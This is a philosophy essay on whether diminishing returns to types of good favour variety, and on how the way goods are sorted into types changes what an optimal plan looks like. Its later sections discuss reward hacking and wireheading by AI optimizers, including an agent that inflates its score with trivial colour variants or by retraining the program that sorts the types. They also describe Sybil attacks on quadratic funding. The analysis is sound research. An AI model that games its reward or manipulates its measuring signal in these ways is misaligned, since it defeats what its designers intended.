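Between Q and P, 195 units of knowledge, friendship and the rest make a difference of 699, but almost 20 million units make a difference of only 0.009 between W and V. Pummer finds it implausible that so many units should count for virtually nothing when far fewer count for so much elsewhere. He thinks the pressure from both sides may push theories of well-being back towards hedonism, a result he calls the big crunch.

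His complaint is more about the ceiling on what the other goods can contribute than about their diminishing returns. If they contributed the logarithm of their amount, the step from Q to P would add about 3.7 and the step from W to V about 10.6, so the larger difference would count for more. But the logarithm has no upper limit, so enough knowledge could make up for any amount of pain. A pluralist who wants to rule this out needs a ceiling, and if the contribution approaches a ceiling smoothly, arbitrarily large differences in amount can hardly matter. The harmonic mean (the power mean with p = −1) makes the ceiling depend on pleasure, so a life with 10 units of pleasure can never score above 20. This avoids sudden jumps, but the score can still barely change when the other goods differ greatly.

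How bad the insensitivity is depends on what the 20 million units consist of. In his example, Pummer adds up all goods other than pleasure as a single quantity. If most of the surplus is the same conversation with the same friend, a believer in diminishing returns will readily accept that the surplus hardly matters. If it consists of thousands of different discoveries and friendships, one ceiling for all of them does seem absurd. Giving each its own curve would raise V's score well above W's, but somebody would have to decide which discoveries and friendships are different enough to count separately.

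Hedonism also faces a version of the argument. It seems plausible that the value of a life of very faint pleasure cannot exceed some limit, however long the life lasts. A hedonist who thinks duration matters must either deny this or also accept a threshold or ceiling. Pummer replies that the intuition that duration matters is much stronger than the intuition that there is such a limit. His case for hedonism therefore depends on how strongly people hold several intuitions, and a committed pluralist may rank them differently.

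### Uncertainty about what is good

Some people defend variety as a hedge against uncertainty about what has value, since a diverse future is more likely to contain something valuable. MacAskill thinks this might explain away the preference for Variety, because someone who knew what has value would not need a hedge. But uncertainty does not by itself favour spreading resources.

*When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) gives the example of a robot that can move one square left or right each turn, or stay put. The robot is uncertain whether the correct reward is for each turn spent on the left square or for each turn on the right. If it assigns a slightly higher probability to the left, its best policy is to go there and stay forever. This looks like Goodharting, in which an agent pursues an imperfect measure of what someone wants until the outcome is bad by that person's standard.

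Armstrong argues that maximizing the more probable reward is not unfair. Suppose someone cares only about the right-hand square and doesn't yet know which reward the robot will find more probable. If each reward has an equal chance of being the more probable one, that person would accept the policy, because moving back and forth between the squares would waste turns in the middle. The policy seems unfair only after the probabilities are known.

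The result changes once each further turn on a square is worth slightly less than the one before. Even when the decline is very mild, the best policy then keeps returning to both squares. A planner with a budget of 100 faces a similar choice if she has a credence of 0.6 that only music matters and 0.4 that only mathematics does, with equal yields. The credences take the place of weights in the formulas for the best mixture:

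| Returns | Music | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 | 0 |
| Square root | about 69 | about 31 |
| Logarithm | 60 | 40 |

The argument for hedging depends on where the curve comes from. If music is what matters, each additional unit of music may still be worth less than the last. In that case, the hedge presupposes the claim it was supposed to explain. Alternatively, the planner may dislike risk and apply the curve to how well things turn out. The case for mathematics then weakens as she learns more. With a square-root curve, mathematics gets about 0.01 units when her credence in music is 0.99, and nothing when she is certain. Someone who prefers Variety even when sure that every life in both worlds is excellent needs a reason other than risk aversion.

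Armstrong thinks that people's values do have diminishing returns. He says that a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is not equivalent to an ideal one, and that people fear strong optimization partly because they know this but write down linear goals. *When Goodharting is optimal* also lists conditions that are needed even with diminishing returns. The correct reward has to be among the candidates, without a penalty for being complicated, and all the candidates need comparable scales. Otherwise an agent puts its effort into whatever most easily gives the highest score. Uncertainty about the shape of the curve raises the same problem. A million units are worth a million under a linear hypothesis but only a thousand under a square-root one, so without rescaling the linear hypothesis dominates the average. Armstrong recommends rescaling but admits that every standard method introduces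 small distortions.

### Better for nobody

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, commenting on Forethought's newsletter, finds it obvious that Homogeneity is the better world. He argues that getting from Homogeneity to Variety means making someone's life worse without making anyone else's better. The universe becomes more varied, but nobody in it benefits from that. He cites Nick Bostrom's remark in *Deep Utopia* that what matters about a utopia is how good it is to live in, not how interesting it is to look at.

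MacAskill's comparison with the environment gives a partial reply. Anyone who believes that art, knowledge or wild nature has value in itself already thinks that a world can be better without being better for anyone. This will reassure pluralists, but people who think that all value is value for someone have no reason to accept it. A second reply returns to the single long life. Someone who chooses varied experiences over repeating the best one makes some moments worse than they could have been, and we don't usually count that as an objection to the choice. Thornley could answer that all the moments belong to one person, who gets to enjoy the variety, whereas separate people don't share a life.

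His objection is strongest when the same people exist in both worlds. As MacAskill describes them, Variety and Homogeneity have the same number of people but not necessarily the same people. The painter at 8 may never exist in Homogeneity, in which case Variety has not made her worse off.

A thought experiment removes this complication by placing two people in sealed rooms, where they will never meet or learn of each other. In one world, the first person has an hour-long foot massage while the second eats a wonderful meal. In the other, both eat such a meal. The massage and the meals all feel equally good. Neither person has any reason to prefer one world to the other, but a rule that applies diminishing returns separately to each kind of experience ranks the first world higher. Critics conclude that the rule counts the preference of an imaginary spectator who looks into both rooms and enjoys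 the contrast.

Adding up well-being also requires a standpoint that nobody has, since nobody feels the total. The critic can reply that a sum counts only what somebody feels, whereas variety is a relation between two people's experiences that neither of them feels. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that addition is neutral, because adding is only one way to combine two people's well-being and someone has to choose it.

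The example may also be too small to test the rule. On the curve ln(1 + y/s), with a scale s of one million hours and each hour worth one unit, the world with a massage and a meal is better than the world with two meals by only about a millionth of the value of one meal. Anyone who objects to near-endless repetition can agree that the two worlds are practically equal, but a believer in Thornley's argument will still deny any difference in value, however often the meal is repeated.

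### Distant lives

If the value of an experience depends on how many similar ones exist, it may depend on events very far away. Suppose a planner can produce either 10 units of music or 9 of mathematics, and scores each kind by the square root of its total amount. With nothing else in the universe, music scores about 3.2 and mathematics 3, so music is better. If a distant galaxy already contains 100 units of music, another 10 add only about 0.5, while the mathematics still adds 3, so mathematics is better. The rule therefore violates separability, the principle that adding the same unaffected population to both options never changes which is better.

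Many philosophers regard this dependence on other lives as a serious fault, because what the ancient Egyptians' lives were like seems irrelevant to whom we should create now. Forethought replies that nobody can value variety and keep separability, because a life is only varied in comparison with others. It also cites a proof by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson that, given some standard axioms, the only separable theories are total utilitarianism and its close relatives, which count each life by how far it rises above a fixed level. MacAskill thinks the dependence is sometimes plausible. If trillions of perfect replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed, he thinks it would seem quite natural to prefer making something new.

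The damage is also limited. The contributions of different types are added together, so distant poetry has no effect on a choice between music and mathematics. Distant music has almost no effect either if the curve is nearly straight up to a scale far beyond 100 units. But with such a curve, the rule differs from a plain sum only when amounts are enormous, and they may be enormous already. One of Forethought's readers points out that we know very little about what exists beyond the visible universe, so under this rule we would know very little about the value of what we do here.

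The problem would be worse in an infinite universe. If every type already exists in endless quantity and the value of each type has a ceiling, nothing anyone does changes the total. Another reader observes that this would include murder. MacAskill concedes that we may well live in such a universe. He leans towards a version of the theory in which infinitesimal improvements count, so an extra good life still breaks a tie between otherwise equal outcomes.

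Ceilings also cause trouble in finite worlds. The same reader objects that if many people had already had lives of perfect bliss but nobody had ever eaten an M&M, giving one person a single M&M could be better than giving bliss to any number of others. With the curve y/(1 + y) and a million units of bliss already in existence, further bliss can add at most about 0.000001 in total. A sweet worth 0.00001 units adds about ten times as much if it counts as a new kind. The obvious reply is that eating an M&M is very much like eating other sweets, and shouldn't get its own curve. Enough bliss would also outweigh the sweet if the curve were unbounded, like the square root.

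Another reader has an identical twin whose life is much like his own, and asks whether this gives him less moral worth than other people. Forethought sees a related problem with any version that sorts whole lives into types. Such a version could favour a small benefit to someone with an unusual life over a larger benefit to a worse-off person with a common one. MacAskill therefore leans towards sorting experiences instead. The twins' similarity would then matter little, because they already share most types of experience with many other people.

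### Variety as a means of discovery

The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* agrees that Variety is the better world and says that most people would overwhelmingly prefer it, though it offers no survey. It disagrees about why, arguing that variety is the condition under which people come to have valuable lives at all, and that treating it as an end in itself gets this backwards.

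The argument draws on Wilhelm von Humboldt, who held that people need both freedom and a variety of situations to develop their powers, and on John Stuart Mill, who used a passage from Humboldt as the epigraph to *On Liberty*. Mill thought that people differ in what makes them flourish and that nobody can know in advance which way of life will suit them, but that a society that allows "experiments in living" gradually finds out. The Cosmos Institute adds that much of this knowledge exists only in practice, scattered among families, trades and communities, so no planner could collect it and calculate the best future.

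This argument values variety as a means of discovering better lives. Comparing Variety with Homogeneity cannot capture that value, because the example already specifies everyone's well-being in both worlds. Outside the example, a civilisation that filled its world with copies of the best life it knew would lose the means of finding a better one. A total utilitarian could accept this and keep experimenting for as long as new discoveries were likely to be worth the effort. If the search ever ended, this argument would no longer count against copying, although MacAskill's still would. The institute replies that no theorist could recognise an end to such a search, citing Karl Popper's point that we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow.

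That point also counts against any fixed list of types. Anyone who draws up the list now must either leave out goods that nobody has discovered yet or assign them in advance to types that may not fit.

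## What splitting and merging types do to the optimum

Lists of goods change as people learn more about what they value. Someone may split music into two types, songs and instrumental pieces, or merge logic and mathematics into one. Neither change affects any concert or proof, so it seems reasonable to want an aggregation rule that gives the same answers before and after. A rule that applies diminishing returns to each type separately and then adds the results cannot do this.

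### Why only a straight line survives every split

Suppose every type has the same weight, so the value of an outcome is f(y₁) + … + f(yₙ). One type contains a + b units of good, and someone splits it into two types that contain a and b. The other terms in the sum stay as they were. For the total to stay the same too, we need

f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b).

This has to hold for all amounts a and b, because a type can be any size and can be split at any point.

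Let c stand for f(1). If we cut one unit into n equal parts, the equation requires the n values f(1/n) to add up to c, so f(1/n) = c/n. Putting m of those parts together gives f(m/n) = cm/n, so f(y) = cy for every fraction y. An amount like √2 isn't a fraction, but it lies between 1.414 and 1.415. If more good never counts for less, f(√2) must lie between 1.414c and 1.415c, and closer fractions narrow the range until only c√2 remains. So f is a straight line through zero, and the rule is the plain sum times a constant.

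If f is strictly concave and starts at zero, splitting a type of size a + b into types of size a and b always increases the total. Between 0 and a + b, the curve lies above the straight line from zero to f(a + b). So f(a) is more than a/(a + b) of f(a + b), and f(b) is more than b/(a + b) of it. These fractions add up to 1, so f(a) + f(b) is greater than f(a + b).

Curves that don't start at zero can behave differently. The logarithm falls to minus infinity as the amount approaches zero, so each new type starts from a very negative value. Dividing 4 units evenly between two types leaves the sum of logarithms unchanged, because log 2 + log 2 = log 4. Dividing 3 units evenly lowers the sum, and dividing 5 raises it. For power curves with negative exponents, any split lowers the total.

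### What the proof depends on

Even if totals matter only for ranking outcomes, so that a split may change them as long as the ranking stays the same, f must still be a straight line, although it no longer has to pass through zero. Imagine two worlds with 100 units of music each. The first has only songs, and the second has half songs and half instrumental pieces. A list that contains only "music" ranks them equally, since it records the same amount for both. Once the list separates songs from instrumental pieces, square roots give the first world 10 and the second 14.1. To preserve the tie, f(a) + f(b) must depend only on a + b, and only straight lines satisfy this.

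The result also holds for rules that don't add up a function of each amount. If a rule's only input is the amount of each type, and merging types never changes the value it assigns, we can merge types one pair at a time until only one is left. The value then depends only on the amount of that type, which is the total amount of good. If more good is better, the rule ranks outcomes exactly as a plain sum does.

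This argument needs two substantial assumptions. The first is that the rule uses no information about types except their amounts. The proof doesn't apply to some weighted rules that also give each type a size, because a split divides the size along with the amount. The second assumption is that all splits and mergers are equally legitimate. The requirement that f never decreases is a much weaker assumption, because it excludes only functions that nobody would use to measure value.

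Many pluralists would reject the second assumption. Hedden and Muñoz, in *Dimensions of Value*, define a dimension of value as a "genuine and distinct" respect in which things can be good or bad, and to which overall value responds. They admit this definition is a bit fuzzy, but it would let someone say that a list is wrong, for instance because it counts bodily and aesthetic pleasure separately when both are good in the same way.

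They also use a sum of square roots to show how balance can matter. A life with 49 units of pleasure and 49 of meaning scores 14, while a life with 100 of pleasure and no meaning scores only 10. Splitting pleasure into bodily and aesthetic pleasure can reverse this ranking without changing either life. If the first life's pleasure is all bodily and the second has 50 units of each kind, the first still scores 14, but the second now scores about 14.1.

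Even Strong Pareto, the principle that Hedden and Muñoz mainly defend, can rank the same options differently depending on the list of dimensions. Under Strong Pareto, one thing is better overall than another if it is better along some dimension and at least as good along all the others. Compare 60 units of songs with a mixture of 25 units of songs and 25 of instrumental pieces. If music is a single dimension, the 60 units are better by Strong Pareto. If songs and instrumental pieces are separate dimensions, each option is better along one of them, so Strong Pareto doesn't rank them, and the mixture has the higher sum of square roots, 10 to 7.7. If Strong Pareto applied to every possible list, including a list with only one dimension, the option with more total good would always be better. Anyone who accepts both Strong Pareto and diminishing returns must therefore hold that some lists are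 mistaken.

### How relabelling moves the budget

Suppose the planner with a budget of 100 and yields of 4 for music and 1 for mathematics now counts music as k types, each with a yield of 4 and the same weight as mathematics. In the best plan, each musical type gets the same spending by symmetry. The ratio of spending on one musical type to spending on mathematics stays the same as when music was a single type, so the ratio for music as a whole is k times as large.

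With the logarithm, all k + 1 types get equal spending, so music gets k/(k + 1) of the budget. With the square root, each musical type gets four times as much as mathematics, so music gets 4k/(4k + 1). The table also includes the curve with p = −1, which originally gave mathematics the larger share.

| Number of musical types | Music's share, p = −1 | Music's share, logarithm | Music's share, square root |
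|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 80% |
| 9 | 82% | 90% | 97.3% |
| 99 | 98% | 99% | 99.7% |

With the logarithm, relabelling music as nine types cuts the budget for mathematics by four-fifths. The logarithm had looked like the most stable of these curves because even a fourfold increase in the yield of music left the budget evenly divided. With the square root, dividing music into four types has the same effect on the budget as making music four times as productive. Either change raises music's share to about 94 per cent.

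When p = −1, splitting music into more types lowers the total score but still moves money towards music, because the planner must spend enough on each type to keep it from becoming scarce. So we can't reliably predict how a split will change the budget from whether it raises or lowers the score.

Under the logarithm, dividing music into 99 types raises the total good from 250 units to 397, close to the 400 that a plain sum would produce. Dividing mathematics into 99 types instead cuts music's share to 1 per cent and the total to 103. A planner can justify any division of the budget by choosing how to count the types. With 73 musical types and 27 mathematical ones, for example, the logarithm gives music 73 per cent.

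Dividing both subjects equally finely restores the original shares for the power curves and the logarithm, because those shares depend only on the relative number of types. It does not restore them for ln(1 + y), because each musical type and its mathematical counterpart then share a smaller budget, and the more productive type gets a larger share of a small budget. Music gets about 50.4 per cent of the total when each subject is one type, 54 per cent when each is ten types, 87.5 per cent when each is a hundred, and all of it when each is 134.

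It is also hard to say what dividing two subjects equally finely would mean. Someone could divide music by composer and mathematics by theorem, but two composers don't obviously differ from each other as much as two theorems do.

### How the total changes with the length of the list

Splitting can also change the value of an outcome when the allocation of resources stays fixed. Suppose a world has 100 units of good, spread evenly over k types. The sum of square roots is k√(100/k), or 10√k. The other columns of the table show the sum of ln(1 + y), the sum of ordinary logarithms, and the power mean, which is the same for every exponent because all the amounts are equal.

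| Number of types | Square root | ln(1 + y) | Logarithm | Power mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 100 |
| 10 | 31.6 | 24.0 | 23.0 | 10 |
| 37 | 60.8 | 48.4 | 36.8 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 69.3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 316 | 95.3 | −2,303 | 0.1 |

With square roots, a longer list of types can raise the score above any limit while the amount of good stays at 100. The sum of ln(1 + y) also rises, but never passes 100. When each type contains very little, ln(1 + y) is almost equal to y, so the total is close to the plain sum and the diminishing returns effectively disappear.

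Splitting types can raise the total value even when each type's contribution has a ceiling. With the saturating curve y/(1 + y), 100 units of a single type are worth 0.99, just below the ceiling of 1. Divided evenly among 100 types, the same units are worth 50, and among 1,000 types they are worth about 91.

The bare logarithm gives the highest score at about 37 types, because its sum peaks when each type contains e (about 2.718) units, and 100/e is about 36.8. This peak depends on the unit of measurement. If we measure the same good in units a tenth of the size, there are 1,000 units, and the peak moves to about 368 types. Changing the unit affects the choice of plan only when the number of types can vary, because on a fixed list it adds the same constant to every plan's score.

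Averaging removes the reward for longer lists but penalizes adding a type that the world has little or none of. In a world with 100 units of music where nobody has thought of sculpture, the power mean with p = 1/2 is 100 if music is the only type on the list. When somebody adds sculpture to the list, the mean drops to 25, although nobody has made or lost anything. Making one unit of sculpture would raise it only to about 30. With the geometric mean, listing sculpture before any exists reduces the score to zero.

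The penalty does no harm while the list is fixed, but it becomes a serious problem when a civilisation compares its present with a future in which it recognises more kinds of good. Discovering sculpture sharply lowers the score under a mean. It raises the score under a sum of square roots, but dividing music into smaller categories can raise that score just as much.

### One type for everything, or one for each token

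If the list has only one type, the rule applies f to the total amount of good. Since f is increasing, the rule ranks outcomes as the plain sum does, and the planner again produces only whatever yields the most good. The curvature of f then affects only choices between gambles.

At the opposite extreme, every token is a separate type. If a performance contains 4 units of good, its value is f(4), and N such performances are worth N times f(4) even if they are identical, so the thousandth copy adds as much as the first. Suppose each performance or proof uses one unit of resource, each proof contains 1 unit of good, and f is the square root. Then 100 performances are worth 200, 100 proofs are worth 100, and 50 of each are worth 150, so the best plan is 100 copies of the best performance.

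Splitting types so finely that each token is its own type brings back the monoculture, because the curve then applies within each token and gives no reason to avoid repeating one. It also favors smaller tokens, even when they are less efficient. Suppose a concert uses 1 unit of resource and contains 4 units of good, while a jingle uses 0.01 and contains 0.03. With 100 units of resource, we can produce 100 concerts containing 400 units of good or 10,000 jingles containing 300. But if each token's score is the square root of the good it contains, the concerts score 200 in total and the jingles about 1,732.

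A footnote in *Value Holism* (Chappell 2011) makes a similar point, which Chappell credits to Dan Halliday, about the length of a life. If the value of a life were the sum of the square roots of the values of its parts, it would be better to spread a fixed amount of utility over a longer time, because √(2x) is less than √x + √x.

This conclusion comes entirely from treating each stretch of time separately, and the size of the effect depends on how long the stretches are. A life with one unit of well-being per year for a hundred years scores 10 as a single part, about 32 when divided into decades, 100 when divided into years and about 346 when divided into months. But dividing a life into shorter stretches doesn't make it go better.

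Chappell's more basic objection to all formulas of this kind is that they assess each part in isolation. The value of having a child, for example, may depend on whether you already have one, and such formulas cannot take this into account, however they transform the results. The extreme list, which treats every token as a new type, has the same problem. Diminishing returns were meant to reflect that more of the same might be worth less, but on this list nothing counts as more of the same.

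Whole lives could also serve as the tokens, which makes the rule prioritarian. Such a rule does nothing to discourage copying, and it makes it easier for large populations of poor lives to outweigh small populations of good ones. Chappell discusses Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, on which any flourishing population is worse than some much larger population of lives barely worth living. A hundred lives at a well-being level of 100 total 10,000 units, so under a plain sum it takes more than 10,000 lives at level 1 to outweigh them. If we instead sum the square roots of each life's well-being, any number over 1,000 is enough.

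Even counting tokens requires deciding where one ends and the next begins. Chappell imagines a groggy patient whose painful operation lasts so long that the moments blur together. He speculates that if nothing in the experience distinguishes one moment from another, they may count as just one. A planner who wants to treat each experience as its own type needs some answer, since four hours of uniform pain could be a single experience or thousands of short ones.

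Forethought defines types of experience by their qualitative character, so two exact copies always belong to the same type. This rules out the most extreme list, but nearly the same problem remains if any qualitative difference makes a new type. For example, 100 versions of the best performance might each have one note a millisecond longer than in the last. Their 400 units of good count as 20 under the square root if they share a type, but as 200 if they are 100 types. An optimizer could seek out such differences deliberately, but even an honest planner using this list would produce a world that sounds the same throughout.

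To secure real variety, a list of types must therefore be fine enough to separate music from mathematics and coarse enough to ignore the length of a single note. The diminishing-returns curve and the budget don't determine how fine the list should be within that range.

### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) faces a small version of this problem in its Human Development Index, which compares countries by health, education and income. According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), each dimension gets a score between 0 and 1, and the index is the geometric mean of the three scores. Education has two indicators, the years of schooling a child can expect and the average years adults have completed. UNDP puts each on a scale from 0 to 1 and takes their arithmetic mean to get the education score.

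Suppose a country scores 0.9 for health, 0.9 for income, 0.9 for children's expected schooling and 0.3 for adults' completed schooling. Its education score is 0.6, so its index is the cube root of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 0.79. If UNDP treated the two schooling indicators as separate dimensions, the index would be the fourth root of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 0.68.

The fall has two causes. First, a high score for children no longer fully makes up for a low one for adults. This change alone would lower the index to about 0.75, as it would if UNDP kept education as a single dimension but took the geometric mean of its two indicators. Second, schooling is counted twice, which raises its share of the index from a third to a half. These scores are levels, so merging them means averaging them, whereas amounts of music are added. The algebra therefore differs slightly from the earlier examples,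 but the index still depends on whether two items share a type.

The Better India's *A First in 35 Years* (2026) reports that India has entered the "high human development" category for the first time, with a score of 0.700. Life expectancy is 72.5 years, children can expect 13 years of schooling, adults have completed 7.3 on average, and national income per person is $10,332. The formula from the 2025 notes gives 0.699 with these rounded figures, which suggests that UNDP used the same method in 2026. If the two schooling measures were separate dimensions, making four in total, India's score would be about 0.668.

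That difference of roughly 0.03 is large for the index. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) puts the global figure's rise at just 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. Regrouping the indicators would therefore change India's score by about as much as the global figure rose in six years at the earlier rate.

India wouldn't necessarily lose its new status, though. The "high" category begins at 0.700, a threshold UNDP originally calculated by putting typical values of the four indicators through the index formula, so a new formula would presumably come with new thresholds. Comparing countries is a better test because it doesn't depend on thresholds. A country that scores 0.75 on all four indicators has an index of 0.75 under either method. The imaginary country with uneven schooling scores higher than that under the official method (0.79), but lower if the schooling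 indicators are separate (0.68).

UNDP combines the two schooling indicators because many developing countries have adults with little schooling but are very eager to get all their children through primary and secondary school. An ordinary mean gives these countries full credit for that effort, since a gain on one indicator can offset an equal loss on the other. This is a judgement about education, and someone who cares especially about adults who missed out on school could reasonably disagree.

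The choice also affects how a government can best raise its score. In UNDP's worked example, Benin scores 0.578 for children's expected schooling and 0.213 for adults' completed schooling. Its official index is 0.515, but it would be about 0.454 with four separate dimensions. Under the official method, a small gain on either schooling indicator raises the index by the same amount, so a government should pursue whichever is cheaper. With separate dimensions, a small gain for adults would raise the index about 2.7 times as much as the same gain for children.

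## How an optimizer exploits the boundaries between types

An optimizer exploits a partition when it follows the written list of types correctly but the result is bad by the list its designers had in mind. A government that raises its Human Development Index through whichever schooling indicator is cheaper to improve is not exploiting the partition. UNDP grouped the two indicators on purpose, so the government's plan is good by UNDP's own standard.

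People who train AI systems with numerical rewards use a related definition. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), following Skalse and colleagues, calls a written reward and a true reward a hackable pair if they rank any two ways of behaving in opposite orders. Whether such a reversal exists depends on which ways of behaving are available. The committee's three plans for music and mathematics produced no reversal, because both lists put the plans in the same order. A fourth plan that gives three-quarters of the budget to music creates one. It scores slightly less than the even split when music counts as one type (6.98 to 7.04), but more when music is divided into two (8.94 to 8.64).

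That reversal would cause little concern, since both plans are good on both lists. The definition of a hackable pair covers any disagreement, however small, but exploitation depends on how badly the highest-scoring plan does on the intended list.

An optimizer can exploit the boundaries between types by choosing outcomes that the list of types sorts badly, or by changing the list. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* draws a similar distinction between reward hacking, where maximizing a simplified reward leads to unexpected and often undesirable behaviour, and wireheading, where an agent manipulates the reward signal. The distinction can be hard to see when a computer program does the sorting. If the program mistakes two copies for different things, that mistake is part of the list, so an optimizer that makes more such copies has only chosen outcomes, whereas an optimizer that retrains the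 program to make the mistake has changed the list.

### A hundred background colours

Suppose a planner has 100 units of resource and maximizes the sum of the square roots of the good from each type of experience. The best known experience yields 1 unit of good per unit of resource. Under the written list of types, two experiences count as different if they differ in any visible feature, even the colour of an object in the background. Changing that colour takes very little resource, so each variant yields 0.99 per unit. Ten truly different experiences are also available, but each yields only 0.5 per unit.

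| Plan | Score if each colour is a type | Score if all colours are one type |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on the best experience | 10 | 10 |
| One unit on each of 100 colour variants | 99.5 | 9.95 |
| Ten units on each of the ten different experiences | 22.4 | 22.4 |

The colour variants score more than four times as high as the next-best option under the written list of types, but they come last under the list the designers had in mind. The intended list counts them as repeats of the best experience, with a little waste.

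A real optimizer would mix these three plans. With square roots, the best plan spends in proportion to yield, and its score is √(budget × total listed yield). Any new type with a positive yield therefore raises the highest possible score, whether or not it resembles something already on the list. The next table shows the best plan on the written list as the optimizer discovers more colours, with the original experience and the ten different ones available throughout.

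| Colour variants discovered | Score on the written list | Budget share of the ten different experiences | Score on the intended list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.5 | 83% | 24.5 |
| 10 | 39.9 | 31% | 20.8 |
| 100 | 102.5 | 4.8% | 14.6 |
| 10,000 | 995 | 0.05% | 10.4 |

The written score goes up while the intended score goes down. Neth calls this pattern proxy failure, in which somebody maximizes a simplified measure and the thing they care about eventually gets worse.

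How much is lost depends on the starting point. Neth examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the simplified measure omits some features that matter, and maximizing it drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value. He points out that people may still end up better off than they began if that value isn't very low. Similarly, in the colour example, the intended score stays above 9.95 however many colours the optimizer finds. A society that had only ever repeated the best experience would therefore lose almost nothing, while one that already had the best mixture would lose more than half of its score.

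The floor is that high only because changing the colour takes few resources. The 100 variants score higher on the written list than the ten different experiences whenever the variants' yields add up to more than 5. Each could yield as little as 0.06, with the change of colour wasting 94 per cent of the resources. The variants would still score 24.5 on the written list, but only 2.4 on the intended one. A planner who ignored variety and repeated the best experience would have scored 10, so a badly drawn list can do more harm than having no diminishing returns at all.

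The model that Neth examines applies when the list of types is too coarse. The measure then omits differences within a type, and the optimizer removes them, so a single type called "music" ends up as copies of one performance. A list that is too fine still contains all the information needed, because anyone could add up the amounts for every colour to recover the intended amounts. The problem is how the rule combines them. Neth mentions measures like this, which track everything that matters but have too simple a form, and leaves them out of the main model.

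If the designers add to the list that background colour doesn't count, the optimizer can still vary the temperature of the room, the length of a pause or the name of a minor character. Three overlooked details with ten settings each give 1,000 combinations, and twenty details with two settings each give more than a million. Because a few overlooked details are enough for the optimizer to exploit, the designers have to think of every detail that doesn't matter.

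### If identical experiences count only once

Nick Bostrom uses the name "Unification" for the view that two brains going through exactly the same states produce only one experience, with two physical bases. He argued against it in a 2006 paper on duplicated brains. Unification seems to offer a reason to value variety, but it puts the boundary between types where an optimizer can exploit it.

Scott Alexander's short story "Answer to Job" uses the same idea to answer the problem of evil. Job asks why God didn't make a world without suffering. God answers that he did, but that two people who experience only perfect bliss are really the same person, so making that world again would add nobody. To create more good, God also had to create different, less perfect worlds in which the good still outweighed the bad, including the one Job lives in.

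In the story, God can create Job's world without using up anything that could have gone into a better one, but a planner with limited resources has to choose. Suppose each experience takes one unit of resource, the budget is 100, and an exact copy adds nothing. A hundred copies of the best experience are then worth 1. A hundred truly different experiences, each worth half as much as the best, are worth 50. A hundred colour variants of the best are worth 99, so the best world here is a mass of almost identical lives.

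MacAskill considered grounding his view in Unification but rejected it, because a huge number of lives that differ only in tiny, unimportant ways is not the varied world he set out to defend. On his own view, a life that barely differs from another counts for no more than an exact copy.

If Unification is true, a hundred colour variants are a hundred experiences and a hundred exact copies are only one. The written boundary is then correct for counting, and it would be misleading to accuse the optimizer of exploiting an error. But a theory of how many experiences exist doesn't determine which differences between them are worth having. Someone who accepts Unification and also prefers variety needs a second principle, with its own list of types or something to replace it.

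### Cutting one good into many

An optimizer can also raise its score without making anything new by breaking up what it already has. When every token was its own type, jingles outscored concerts even though the jingles contained less good. An orchestra could gain similarly by performing the four movements of a symphony on separate evenings, if the list has a type for each movement.

Under square-root scoring, splitting a good into k equal pieces of different types raises the total score whenever more than 1/k of the good survives the split. With four pieces, more than a quarter must survive, and with a hundred pieces, more than a hundredth.

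Universities have a version of this problem. Neth describes a department that uses its publication count as a proxy for research success and ends up flooding journals with variations of the same paper, so the count rises while the research gets worse. A plain count gives every published paper full credit, so several slight papers score higher than one large one.

Quadratic funding, a method of dividing a subsidy among public projects according to how much people give to them, uses the same arithmetic. Each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions, and the subsidy covers the difference between this figure and what people gave. Here the contributors are the types. A second unit from the same person adds less than a first unit from somebody new, so the formula favors projects with broad support. If a hundred people give 1 unit each, the square roots add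 up to 100 and the project receives 10,000 units, whereas a project that gets 100 units from one person receives only 100.

But the formula operates on accounts, and one person can open many. Somebody who spreads 100 units across 100 false accounts also gets the project 10,000 units, of which 9,900 come from the subsidy. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. With n accounts the project receives 100n units, so each extra account adds 100. A fee for opening an account would have to exceed 100 units to make the attack unprofitable.

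The attack also hurts honest projects when the subsidy is limited. Suppose the organizers have only 9,900 units to give away, and a second project has a hundred real supporters who give 1 unit each. The formula gives both projects an equal claim, so each gets 4,950, and half the money meant for broad support goes to one person's project.

Checking identities stops false accounts, but it doesn't stop someone from giving 1 unit each to a hundred real people and asking them to pass it on. The partition into persons is then accurate, but it is the wrong one for measuring how broad the support is. An organizer could discount contributions from people who always back the same projects, which would replace the sharp boundary between persons with a degree of similarity. This risks reducing the influence of honest friends with similar tastes too.

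### Types that nobody cares about

The colour variants were copies of something excellent, but an optimizer can also look for activities unlike anything on the list, which nobody thought worth including. Suppose that polishing doorknobs in alphabetical order of their owners' surnames gives a faint satisfaction, which the rule counts as 0.01 units of good per unit of resource. The designers would give this activity no resources.

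How many resources it gets depends on the curve. Suppose it joins music, with a yield of 4, and mathematics, with a yield of 1:

| Curve | Music | Mathematics | Doorknobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 79.8% | 20.0% | 0.2% |
| Logarithm | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| p = −1 | 4.3% | 8.7% | 87.0% |

The curves that most strongly favor balance are also the most vulnerable to a worthless type, because under them the planner compensates for a low yield by spending more. With square roots, a single worthless type takes little of the budget, but 500 of them with the same yield would together take half.

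The curves also differ in who has a reason to add such a type. With square roots, an empty type leaves the score unchanged and funding a new one can raise it, so an optimizer gains by inventing more types. With the curve for p = −1, an extra type always lowers the highest score the planner can reach, so an optimizer that only maximizes the score would gain from a shorter list. The pressure to add doorknob polishing would then come from people who enjoy it and want it to receive nearly nine-tenths of the budget.

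A strange type may not be worthless. MacAskill thinks that a future full of joyful and very different human lives could still fall far short of the best one if it contained no minds unlike ours. Someone who cares only about recognisably human goods would see spending resources on alien forms of life as an exploit, while MacAskill would see it as part of the rule's purpose. Calling a plan an exploit requires an intended list of types, and the designers may disagree about whether strange cases belong on it or have no view.

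### Changing the judges

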